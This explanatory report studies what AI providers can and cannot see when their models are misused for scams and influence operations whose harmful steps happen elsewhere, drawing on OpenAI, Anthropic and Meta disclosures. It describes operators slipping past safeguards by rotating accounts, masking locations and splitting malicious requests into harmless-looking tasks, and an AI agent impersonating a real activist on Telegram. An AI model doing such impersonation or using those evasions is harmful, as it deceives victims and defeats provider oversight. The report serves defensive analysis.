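# Detecting AI misuse when the harmful step happens off the provider's platform

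## What an AI provider can see, and where its view ends

Commercial AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their makers control. Fraudsters and propagandists use these models for roughly the same tasks as office workers do, including writing, translating, planning and coding. They then use the results elsewhere, for example in a Telegram chat, on a fake news site or in a radio bulletin. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, receives every request, but it cannot see the place where somebody reads the message, believes it and perhaps sends money.

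Providers look for this kind of misuse anyway. OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025, describing misuse they found and the users they banned for it. Many of the cases are scams, and many others are influence operations, which try to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. What a provider can establish about either depends mostly on which stages of the operation use its model.

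### One scam in six stages

A recovery scam targets fraud victims by offering to get their lost money back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one that the company named "False Witness" and that was very likely run from Cambodia.

The operators invented at least six law firms and used ChatGPT accounts to generate social media posts, messages in a lawyer's voice, a New York State Bar membership card, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help. They reached people through social media, online ads and websites, including one that impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and steered them to Telegram and other private messaging apps. There, they worked to gain their targets' trust, then asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit or a consultation charge, with instructions to pay in cryptocurrency and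 send a screenshot as proof.

OpenAI could see much of the middle of the scam. The scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, so the company could read a fair amount of the conversations as well as the forged documents. The scammers' inputs suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The usual position, stage by stage, is something like this:

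| Stage | What the AI provider can observe | Who else can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Account details, payment method, network address, times of use | The card issuer; a reseller, if the operators use one |
| Planning | Whatever the operators work out with the model | Usually nobody outside the group |
| Generating material | Requests and replies, for its own model only | Other AI providers, for their share |
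| Delivering it | Nothing directly | The messaging service or social network; the recipient; everyone, if the post is public |
| Harming the target | Replies or notes that the operators feed back to the model | The victim; sometimes the messaging service or social network, through user reports |
| Collecting the money or effect | Claims that the operators type in | Banks, payment firms and crypto exchanges; the victim; for propaganda, the press and the public |

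Operators can also split the generation stage between different companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation in rural Bangladesh, run by one man with a script, who had Claude write at least 1,500 prompts for an image generator. Claude does not produce images, so Anthropic supposes that he sent the prompts to other companies' models. Those companies would have seen little more than the image requests.

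### Content, metadata and two ways in

Content is the text, images or files in a request and in the model's reply. Metadata is what the provider records about the request apart from its content: which account sent it, when, from what network address, how many other requests came with it, who paid and how. Investigators use the two together. OpenAI traced one small set of accounts to mainland China partly by metadata, since the users kept mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, services that mask a user's location. The rest of the evidence came from content. The users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, the mainland standard, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones.

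When either conversation content or account metadata fails to reveal misuse or who is behind it, the other sometimes can. The people behind three Iranian state-aligned accounts hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but, according to Anthropic, repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. In another case, the requests got past the company's classifiers, but the logins came through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not store content after processing it, leaving mostly metadata.

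What a provider can see also depends on how a request arrives. In an app such as ChatGPT, the account holder is usually the person typing, and the provider holds a conversation that an investigator can read from the beginning. An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. The customer paying for the connection may be serving thousands of people whom the provider cannot name. The provider receives what the software sends, typically a standing instruction, some of the conversation so far and the newest input. It may never see the product in which the reply appears.

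API traffic is regular, which helps investigators. The Bangladeshi operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts each time. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, but a new account does not change the pattern of requests. Anthropic expects the operator to return, so it has built detections around the operation's behavior.

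### What end-to-end encryption hides, and from whom

When a scammer copies a victim's WhatsApp reply into ChatGPT for translation, OpenAI can read the copy like any other prompt, even though WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption. That encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the service that carries it. The prompt is a separate message to OpenAI, and it has to arrive in readable form for the model to process it.

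Anthropic found an operation aligned with the Chinese government that was trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operation used tools unrelated to Claude to extract messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It then had Claude turn them into structured data, including profiles of people whom debt or family separation might make easier to recruit. WhatsApp's encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading group messages, but Anthropic could read them once the operators had pasted them into prompts.

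The provider would not see delivery even if the channel had no encryption. Telegram's ordinary chats lack end-to-end encryption, so Telegram can read them, and anyone can read a public post on X, but neither passes through OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers on the way to its reader. The same is true of an FM broadcast, which anyone in range can hear. When a Russian-speaking operator was using Claude to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from outside researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. End-to-end encryption does limit what the messaging service can contribute to an investigation, since it leaves that service with metadata and whatever its users report.

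### Drafting, chatbot loops and agents

So the provider never sees the delivery channel itself. How much it learns about delivery indirectly depends on how the operators have connected the model to the rest of their work.

The simplest arrangement is drafting, in which a user copies text out of the model and sends nothing back. A marketer in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with explicit instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment, and in several sessions had it package them with a copy-all button. The instructions were a very clear sign of deception, but Anthropic could not tell from the prompts which accounts posted the tweets or whether they had any effect on readers.

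To find out where its models' output was posted, a provider has to search for the text, as an outsider would. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for a group of Russian ChatGPT users and found their posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Most of the posts promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website was the core of the scheme, but OpenAI's models had generated none of its articles; in a sample of 36, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A provider that looked only at its own records would have seen some promotional posts and missed the institute they promoted. Searching works only for public text. If the users had sent their drafts by private message, OpenAI would have had nothing to match them against.

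Even operations that use a model to draft text reveal some of their off-platform activity to the provider, because operators also use the model for other tasks. One of the Russian users repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize posts from a set of Telegram channels, which pointed OpenAI toward those channels.

A chatbot loop gives the provider much more. Software sends each victim's reply to the model, the model writes the next message, and the software passes it on, so the provider receives both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. The "False Witness" scammers ran a slower version by hand, pasting messages in for translation. Anthropic counted roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026 from one network of dating apps with AI personas. The provider still sees only what the software forwards. It gets the victim's words, usually without the victim's name, and may be unable to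 tell from a given exchange what the app charges or what its users think they are talking to.

An agent is a model that can use tools, which are software functions for things like opening a web page, running code or sending a message. The model issues a command, the operators' software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. If the agent sends messages this way, the provider can see the command and often the confirmation. The closest case in Anthropic's report involves people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. They had a shared AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account, read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who to Anthropic's knowledge did not know that an AI was involved. Anthropic could report far more than in a case where the model only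 drafts text, including that the impersonation accounts sent one fabricated headline to more than 30 contacts at once and that the network analyzed some 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles. But it could not confirm how much genuine engagement the network's other accounts drew on social media.

Even when an operation is automated, the provider may not see where its output is published. The Bangladeshi program called Claude to generate text, and a separate script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube, sometimes months ahead. Anthropic reconstructed the pipeline but could not identify the specific channels that published the whole output.

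### Account checks, classifiers and investigators

A provider can check an account without reading its content, by looking at where the user connects from, whether the phone number and payment card look genuine, and whether the account shares infrastructure with banned accounts. These checks are fairly easy to evade, as the Iranian users with foreign phone numbers showed. Classifiers, automated systems that score a request or reply for signs of prohibited use, can screen more content than staff could read and block an exchange immediately. The model itself may also refuse a request. Human investigators handle cases raised by these systems or by outside tips. They work out which accounts belong together, search the open internet, try to identify the operators, and ban the accounts. The provider then uses what they learn about an operation's habits to update its automated detections.

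Blocking and refusing work best when a single request reveals the misuse. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages on free accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed less consistently when the user split the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Detecting this requires an investigator or stateful monitoring, which combines evidence from many requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar approach that focuses on patterns of behavior rather than isolated interactions with a model.

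Leads from outside the provider's systems seem to matter quite a lot. The Kenyan investigation started with a tip from OpenAI about returning offenders on OpenAI's platform. In a case that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, an early sign was public. On September 11, 2025, the network's supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

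### Acting early, and measuring how far it went

Anthropic considers it an advantage to be where the content is produced. It argues that a social network usually notices an operation when the content is already circulating, whereas Anthropic "may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." But it says its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live," after which it relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

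The claim to an early view is plausible, and the company does have cases to support it, such as a commercial surveillance platform that it caught at the pilot stage. Its influence cases support it less well. In all nine of them, some material had reached at least one outside platform. Anthropic counts the LKM network as an early disruption, and that network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. "Early" in that instance means before the sites had found real readers. (Some of this may be selection, since an operation that never posted anything makes a thin case study.)

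To describe how far an influence operation got, both companies use a six-category scale that Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, proposed in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the categories as follows:

1. The operation spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
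4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* describes the scale as attractive because analysts can apply it without measuring whether anyone changed their behavior. Nearly everything the scale measures lies outside the provider's records, so analysts have to search the public internet to rate an operation, and the rating can be no better than that search. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above 2. Anthropic rated the Kenyan tweets 1, and OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of 3. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian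 operation in Latin America 5, its first rating at that level according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Readers probably should not rely much on small differences between ratings. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the LKM network, which used websites and X accounts and also had no breakout, in Category Two. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms, so the Bangladeshi case looks closer to Category Two.

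*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality, but works less well where wide exposure is unnecessary, as when an AI persona builds a relationship with one person at a time. The cloned Telegram account is a fair example. Anthropic rated that whole operation a 2 based on the platforms it used, and the rating doesn't measure how the impersonation affected the activist or his contacts inside Iran. The scale doesn't help with scams, because a fraud can succeed completely inside one private chat. The relevant measure is the money lost, which the provider usually knows only from what the scammers type.

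## A romance scam completed on Telegram: OpenAI's "Date Bait" case

In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer for running a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. It named the operation "Date Bait" and judged that it very likely came from Cambodia. The scheme combined a romance scam, which takes people's money for a partner who doesn't exist, with a task scam, which has them pay to complete small assignments in the hope of a larger reward. The important conversations took place on Telegram and the money moved through banks and digital wallets, so OpenAI couldn't observe either directly. It could still describe the scheme from the first ad to the last demand because the operators did so much of their work in ChatGPT.

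OpenAI divides scams like this into a ping, a zing and a sting. The ping is the cold contact, the zing is the attempt to stir an emotion such as attraction, excitement or fear, and the sting is the demand for money. OpenAI first described this pattern in June 2025 for "Wrong Number", a task scam that also likely came from Cambodia and offered people more than $5 for a single TikTok like. An offer like that in a first text message combines the ping and the zing.

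### The ping: social media ads and an AI receptionist

The operators had ChatGPT design a logo and write promotional texts for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. They ran the texts as paid ads on social media, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to reach Indonesian men interested in luxury.

OpenAI had the ad copy because its model had written it, but the social network that sold the ad space had the data on how many men saw or clicked on the ads. This gap in OpenAI's data is significant because OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key driver of the scam's engagement.

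The ads linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. OpenAI doesn't say which model ran the chatbot, but OpenAI knew the chatbot's instructions and the network had access to OpenAI's API, so the model was probably one of OpenAI's. If so, OpenAI received the chatbot's instructions and whatever each man typed until he followed the link.

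### The zing: from receptionist to mentor

On Telegram, human workers using ChatGPT shared the job with software connected to the API. The receptionist sent increasingly romantic and sexually explicit messages, then invited the target to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he found profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes.

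Once the target seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete missions, each costing more than the last. He might have to buy a "VIP card", then support a "chosen girl" in a competition, then pay a hotel deposit.

OpenAI received the automated part of the scam through its API, but received the human part only when a worker pasted a victim's message into ChatGPT for translation or asked for help with a reply. It had no record of replies that Indonesian-speaking workers typed directly into Telegram. There may have been many of these, since the scam center employed Indonesian speakers.

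Pasting text into ChatGPT seems to be very common among scam workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had survived trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers followed a standard copy-and-paste routine to polish drafts, translate messages and produce replies, sometimes pasting in the victim's whole side of the conversation. The researchers found interviewees through aid organizations, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample is not random, but selection alone is unlikely to explain why all 34 used ChatGPT.

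Individual accounts are similar. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan named Duncan Okindo describes four months of forced work in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. He posed as a wealthy investor to American real estate agents, and when they asked him about cryptocurrency or local housing markets, he copied their questions into ChatGPT. Reuters could not verify his full account, but it broadly matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told its reporters.

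A provider that receives these conversations may still fail to recognize them as a scam. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 synthetic dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and ran three moderation tools over every message. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and every flag was a false positive. For example, it classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of comparable tax-scam dialogues but correctly flagged none of the romance dialogues. Vendors offer these tools to outside developers, so the test doesn't measure what OpenAI's own investigators can find. Still, the results suggest that a case like Date Bait is easier to recognize from the demands for money and the paperwork behind them than from the flirting.

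### The sting: the "kill"

The scammers called the final, larger payment the "kill". To get it they invented charges such as "compensation settlements" and "verification deposits". One letter that a scammer shared with ChatGPT told a victim to pay 20,500,000 rupiah to fix a fictitious data-processing error, after which he would receive a bonus of 39,860,000 rupiah. (OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000, which looks like a slip by a factor of ten. It comes to about $1,200 or $1,300.)

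When a victim had sent as much money as he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked his case as closed. OpenAI inferred this last step, too, from messages the scammers had pasted into ChatGPT.

A provider could easily lose sight of a scam at this stage. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff did only first contact and trust-building, then had to hand the victim to senior specialists. Insiders considered the extraction too critical to automate. A specialist who speaks the victim's language and knows the routine by heart has little need for a chatbot. Date Bait's operators kept using ChatGPT through the extraction stage, which is why OpenAI knows about the letter.

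### The scam center's office work

Some of the most revealing material was administrative. The supervisors spoke Chinese and the workers Indonesian, so they used ChatGPT to translate. They also asked it how to connect their software to OpenAI's API, update the fake dating site and analyze their accounts. They used it to track the performance of three departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team".

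They also had ChatGPT generate daily reports listing each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him, and an estimated "kill value" in rupiah. This was the amount the scammers thought they could take from him at the end. So OpenAI sometimes had both this estimate and the victim's name, or at least the name he had given. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and stated their occupation as "scammer".

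Scam centers have shifts, departments and payrolls to manage, and ChatGPT is useful for that kind of office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a center, very likely in Myanmar, that used the model to organize schedules and allocate desks and dormitory beds. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study worried about surveillance by the Chinese government, rather than by American companies, and had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for that reason.

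Unlike the chats, this paperwork shows an investigator the operation's purpose. Anyone could write a romantic message in Indonesian, but no honest dating agency would keep a daily list of how much to take from each customer before blocking him. OpenAI made a related observation about suspected North Korean operatives applying for remote jobs under false identities: building AI into every step probably made them more efficient, but "it also increased their exposure."

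### Payments, victims and work done without the model

OpenAI could read the demands for payment and the scammers' notes on who had paid, but it could not see money arrive in an account. The kill values don't show how much victims paid, because each is a forecast of what a victim might still hand over. Their total would roughly indicate how much more the scammers hoped to collect.

OpenAI also couldn't see work done without the model. The "Wrong Number" case suggests how much this can be, because one of that scam's text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator's phone. ChatGPT had generated that text, but apparently not the early messages that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram. Those were routine lines that would suit any target, so the scammers had little reason to generate new ones each time. Okindo's bosses likewise handed out scripts that laid out the scam day by day over a week.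 If Date Bait's workers had similar ready-made messages, OpenAI would have seen mostly the parts of conversations that went off script.

OpenAI describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", and Sophia (2026) repeated that figure as OpenAI's estimate in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, a summary for the news agency Reuters. OpenAI is more careful in its assessment of impact, where it says its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs. These suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says it could not verify either claim.

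The two versions count different things, because a target is someone the scammers are talking to and a victim is someone who has paid. A center talking to 300 men at once might take money from 20 in a month, or from more than 300 if it moves on to new targets quickly. OpenAI does not explain how it got from one figure to the other.

The scammers' reports deserve some trust because they wrote them for their own supervisors, not to persuade OpenAI, and because a business that plans its staffing around expected payments needs roughly accurate books. But the workers who supply the numbers may have strong reasons to inflate them. Okindo's bosses expected at least two real estate agents a day to deposit money, and he said they beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. The inputs also leave out whatever the center did without ChatGPT, so the estimate could be too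 high or too low.

Indonesian complaint figures provide a rough outside check. In January 2026, the national news agency ANTARA reported that the country's Anti-Scam Center had received 3,494 reports linked to romance scams by the end of 2025, with losses of 49.19 billion rupiah ($3.2 million). The center began taking reports in November 2024, according to RRI's *OJK Strengthens Consumer Protection System Amid Rise in Digital Fraud Cases* (2026), so it received an average of roughly 250 to 270 romance-scam reports a month nationwide.

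If Date Bait defrauded hundreds of men a month, it alone had about as many victims as the entire country reported, or more. This is possible, because men who paid a fake escort service have an obvious reason not to report it, and the Anti-Scam Center may file a scam built on paid tasks under another heading. Still, the comparison is a reason to treat "hundreds a month" as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The same figures give an average loss of about 14 million rupiah (some $900) per report, so the letter's demand for 20.5 million rupiah looks fairly ordinary.

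Victims' own words, when a provider has them, are better evidence of payment than scammers' tallies. In the "Wrong Number" case, OpenAI could read conversations in which the supposed employees demanded refunds. People don't usually ask for a refund unless they have paid, so at least some of them had, though the demands are weak evidence of how many.

Targets also use ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in a suspicious message and asking whether it is a scam. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, and it had seen people ask about every operation it described at the time. These questions show a provider what targets received, which it otherwise can't see. They probably overrepresent people who were suspicious enough not to pay.

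OpenAI has not solved this problem since. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI again estimated the number of targets from the scammers' communications and again could not verify the losses.

### Fake lawyers and fake consultants

Two other cases that OpenAI published alongside Date Bait show how much depends on what the operators need help with.

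The first is "False Witness", the recovery scam run by fake law firms. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate their private messages with targets, and sometimes asked for the reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. OpenAI could therefore read, for example, the "lawyers" claiming to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had recovered everything, then demanded their fees in advance.

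The False Witness scammers could not comfortably read or answer their American targets' messages without a translator. Date Bait had Indonesian speakers on its staff, and some of its translation was for communication between those workers and their Chinese-speaking bosses. Because of this difference, one would expect OpenAI to have seen relatively more of the office's internal workings in Date Bait and relatively more of the victims' conversations in False Witness. Its accounts of the two cases roughly match that expectation.

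Even in False Witness, OpenAI lacked information that victims could have provided. The FBI has asked people defrauded by fictitious law firms to report to its field offices and its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and advises them to keep records of every interaction, including recordings of video chats. In a separate alert about scammers who impersonate the complaint center, the FBI could use complainants' reports to describe how contact began. Some had received an email or a phone call, and others had seen an ad on social media or a forum.

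In "Silver Lining Playbook", OpenAI saw even less of what happened next. The users behind a supposed Hong Kong consultancy called Nimbus Hub asked ChatGPT for English emails inviting state-level US officials, and policy analysts working in business and finance, to paid consultations.

Each requested draft had to present the firm as an established authority, flatter the recipient's public-sector background, promise bonuses while staying vague about the work, and describe that work as relaxing and confidential. Each was also meant to move the recipient to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. For one draft, the user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American living in Shanghai. The user of one account also asked how to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, for use on live video.

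OpenAI knew a good deal about the approach the users were planning, and noted that it resembled the way a foreign intelligence service recruits. But OpenAI could not determine whether they had sent any emails, because they brought nothing back to ChatGPT that would have shown an email going out or a reply coming in. The lack of that evidence also made their intent harder to establish, since some of their requests looked much like ordinary requests for recruitment letters or help installing software.

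OpenAI found no evidence in the accounts that anyone had replied. That is some evidence that no one did, because people who prompted in Chinese and needed help writing English might well have wanted help with a reply in English, as the False Witness scammers did. But they could also have read a short reply unaided or used another translation tool, and if a recipient had agreed to the video call, the rest of the approach would have been spoken.

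In all three cases, how much of the private exchange OpenAI could see depended on how the operators worked. A scam center that hired fluent English speakers, or translated its messages with a model running on its own computers, could keep operating much as before, but OpenAI would no longer see most of the conversation.

Automation through a commercial API would have the opposite effect, and scammers have some reason to want it. In a week-long trial with 22 volunteers, Gressel and colleagues found that 46% installed a harmless app when an AI chat partner asked them to, compared with 18% for a human partner. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so real scammers might do better. Insiders told the researchers that the main obstacle to automation was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access. If that changes, more of these conversations will run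 through a provider's servers from start to finish, as they did in the network of AI dating apps that Anthropic found.

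## A scam centre seen from two sides: WhatsApp and OpenAI in Cambodia

OpenAI was not the only company with records of "Wrong Number", the task scam that reached one of its own investigators by text message. In August 2025, WhatsApp's parent company Meta announced that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI had disrupted scams that they could link to a criminal center in Cambodia. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) doesn't use the name "Wrong Number", but it cites OpenAI's account and describes the same offers, including payment for fake likes and a pyramid scheme based on renting scooters. (OpenAI had found ChatGPT users writing on behalf of a "Lightning Shared Scooter Co".)

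The scammers had ChatGPT write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. From there they quickly sent targets to Telegram, where the job was to like TikTok videos. They told targets how much they had supposedly earned, then asked them to deposit money in a cryptocurrency account as the next task. Meta thinks scam centers move people between services so that each company sees only a small part of the scam.

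### What the 6.8 million figure counts

In the same announcement, Meta said that WhatsApp had banned over 6.8 million accounts that it had linked to scam centers worldwide from January to June 2025. Some coverage conflated this total with the joint case in Cambodia. *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* (Paganini, 2025) credited all the removals to the joint effort with OpenAI and placed them mainly in Cambodia. The subheading of SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Takes Down 6.8 Million Accounts Linked to Criminal Scam Centers* likewise linked the scams to a single center in Cambodia, although the article described centers targeting people around the world. Neither Meta nor OpenAI said how many WhatsApp accounts belonged to the Cambodian center.

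The total is also a poor measure of how many people the scams reached. Meta says it took accounts down before the centers could use them, so many had probably never messaged anyone. The 6.8 million bans in six months average about 1.1 million a month, which is modest by WhatsApp's standards. KVN (2025) reports in *WhatsApp* that the service banned more than 9.7 million accounts in India alone in February 2025, for violations of all kinds.

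### What each company could see

Neither company has published everything it had on the case. Judging by how the services work, the division was probably something like this:

| Step | OpenAI | WhatsApp | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text message | The wording, since ChatGPT wrote it | Nothing | The phone carrier; the recipient |
| WhatsApp chat | Messages that the scammers pasted in for translation | Accounts, phone numbers, times and groups; the words only if somebody reported them | The recipient |
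| "Mentor" on Telegram | Messages pasted in for translation | Nothing | Telegram; the recipient |
| Liking videos | Instructions and tallies, if the scammers translated them | Nothing | TikTok |
| Deposit | The demand, if the scammers translated it | Nothing | The crypto exchange; the victim |

OpenAI had the information in its column because the scammers needed a translator. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their Chinese replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. These translations gave OpenAI the names of the fake employers, which recurred across many conversations. WhatsApp had the phone numbers, which OpenAI would have known only if someone had typed them into ChatGPT.

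A similar Cambodian operation, which OpenAI described in October 2025, shows the difference more clearly. The scammers texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. OpenAI could see that the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block, which is close to proof that the investors were fictitious. WhatsApp presumably saw several accounts taking turns in a new group, as they would in a real investment club.

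WhatsApp banned the groups anyway. The operators then used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI could therefore see how the scammers responded to the ban, but WhatsApp could read the messages only if a recipient reported them.

### Finding abuse without reading messages

WhatsApp bans groups even though it can't read their messages. *Stopping Abuse* (2019), its white paper on bulk and automated messaging, describes checks at three stages: when an account registers, while it sends messages, and when other users react to it. The paper is old, but WhatsApp's monthly reports for India have described the same three stages in their standard wording, which Commsrisk quotes.

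When an account registers, WhatsApp has its phone number, network address and mobile carrier. Its software checks whether somebody recently abused a similar number and whether suspicious accounts have used the same network. In 2019, about 20% of bans happened at registration, before the account had sent any messages.

Once an account is active, WhatsApp can measure how fast it sends messages. In the white paper's example, an account registers and, five minutes later, tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. WhatsApp automatically bans accounts that do this, as well as accounts that rapidly create dozens of groups. It also checks whether the app shows "typing" before each message, because crude automation software may fail to imitate that.

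Detecting less obvious cases depends on the contact graph, the record of who communicates with whom. A new account may message dozens of people who don't have its number saved. This could be the start of a spam campaign or somebody announcing a new phone number, so WhatsApp also considers how suspicious the registration looked. In the "Wrong Number" case, one cold message went to eight phone numbers at once, none of them in the recipient's contacts, and one person left the group immediately. A messaging service could record all of this without reading the message. A Facebook spokesperson quoted in Security Boulevard's *Facebook Announces Messenger Security Features that Don’t Compromise Privacy* (2020) described similar methods for Messenger, which used who was talking to whom, when and how often, along with other attributes of the accounts.

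The encryption also doesn't cover some content, such as profile photos, which WhatsApp scans for child exploitation imagery. As far as outsiders know, WhatsApp can also read group names, which would have helped it detect groups posing as an investment firm.

Many of these checks target automation, but much of the work in a scam centre is manual. A trafficked worker who types to one victim at a time sends messages at a normal speed and triggers the typing indicator like anyone else. I expect registration data to be more useful against such a centre, since hundreds of workers may share a building, an internet connection and a batch of SIM cards.

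It is unclear how much WhatsApp can do before users complain. In 2019, it was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behavior, over 75% of them without a recent user report. In India in February 2025, it banned 9.7 million accounts, but only about 1.4 million of them, or some 14%, before any user had reported them. These figures don't show a decline, because they cover different places and kinds of abuse, and "no recent report" is a looser condition than "no report". But they suggest that user reports matter a good deal.

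Meta has also added warnings that leave the judgment to the user. WhatsApp shows a safety overview when a stranger adds someone to an unfamiliar group, and in March 2026 it began alerting users to suspicious requests to link a new device to their account (Meta, 2026). When a chat with a new contact shows patterns common in scams, Messenger can ask the user to share recent messages for an AI scam check, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta's Messenger gets a cryptographic shield nobody asked about but everyone needed* (2026) explains that Messenger can also check a clicked link against a database of malicious sites without Meta's servers seeing the address. That check would do little about an ordinary invitation to Telegram, because the link leads to a legitimate service.

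### What a user report reveals

The recipient's phone holds the messages in readable form, so it can pass them on. When a user reports a sender or group, WhatsApp receives the last five messages that the sender or group sent to that user, along with the sender's or group's ID and the time and type of each message, such as text or image. WhatsApp does not notify the reported sender or group. WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone* describes reporting and blocking as separate choices, so when a user only blocks a scammer, WhatsApp gets a sign that the contact was unwanted but no message text.

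Software sorts the reports, and people read some of the messages. WhatsApp's director of communications acknowledged in ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* that contractors in Austin and elsewhere review messages to find "the worst" abusers. The encryption stays intact because one of the two people in the conversation has chosen to show the messages to the company.

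Five messages are probably enough to recognize a task scam that offers absurd wages and then sends a link to Telegram. They are less useful for a romance scam that has run for weeks, since the last five might be an argument about why the victim has stopped replying. Messenger reviewers see more, up to 30 recent messages, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*.

### How message franking verifies a report

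If a service can't read its users' messages, a malicious user could invent one and report it to get somebody else banned. Message franking, named after the franking of physical mail, prevents this. The service stamps each message as it passes through, without reading it.

Facebook introduced the technique for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the same message and key gets the same code, but without the key it is infeasible to produce a valid one. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) sets out the procedure, which in slightly simplified notation goes as follows:

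1. The sender's app generates a random number $N$ and adds it to the message. Calling the result $M$, the app computes a tag $T = \mathrm{HMAC}(N, M)$. It encrypts $M$, including $N$, and sends Facebook the encrypted message with $T$ attached.
2. Facebook can't read $M$, but it computes a second tag, $R = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, T \parallel c)$. Here $K$ is a key that only Facebook has, $c$ is the context (such as the sender, recipient and time), and the bars mean that Facebook joins the two together. It forwards both tags with the encrypted message.
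3. The recipient's app decrypts the message, finds $N$ and checks that $T$ is correct. If it isn't, the app discards the message without showing it. Otherwise, it stores the message, the tags and the context.
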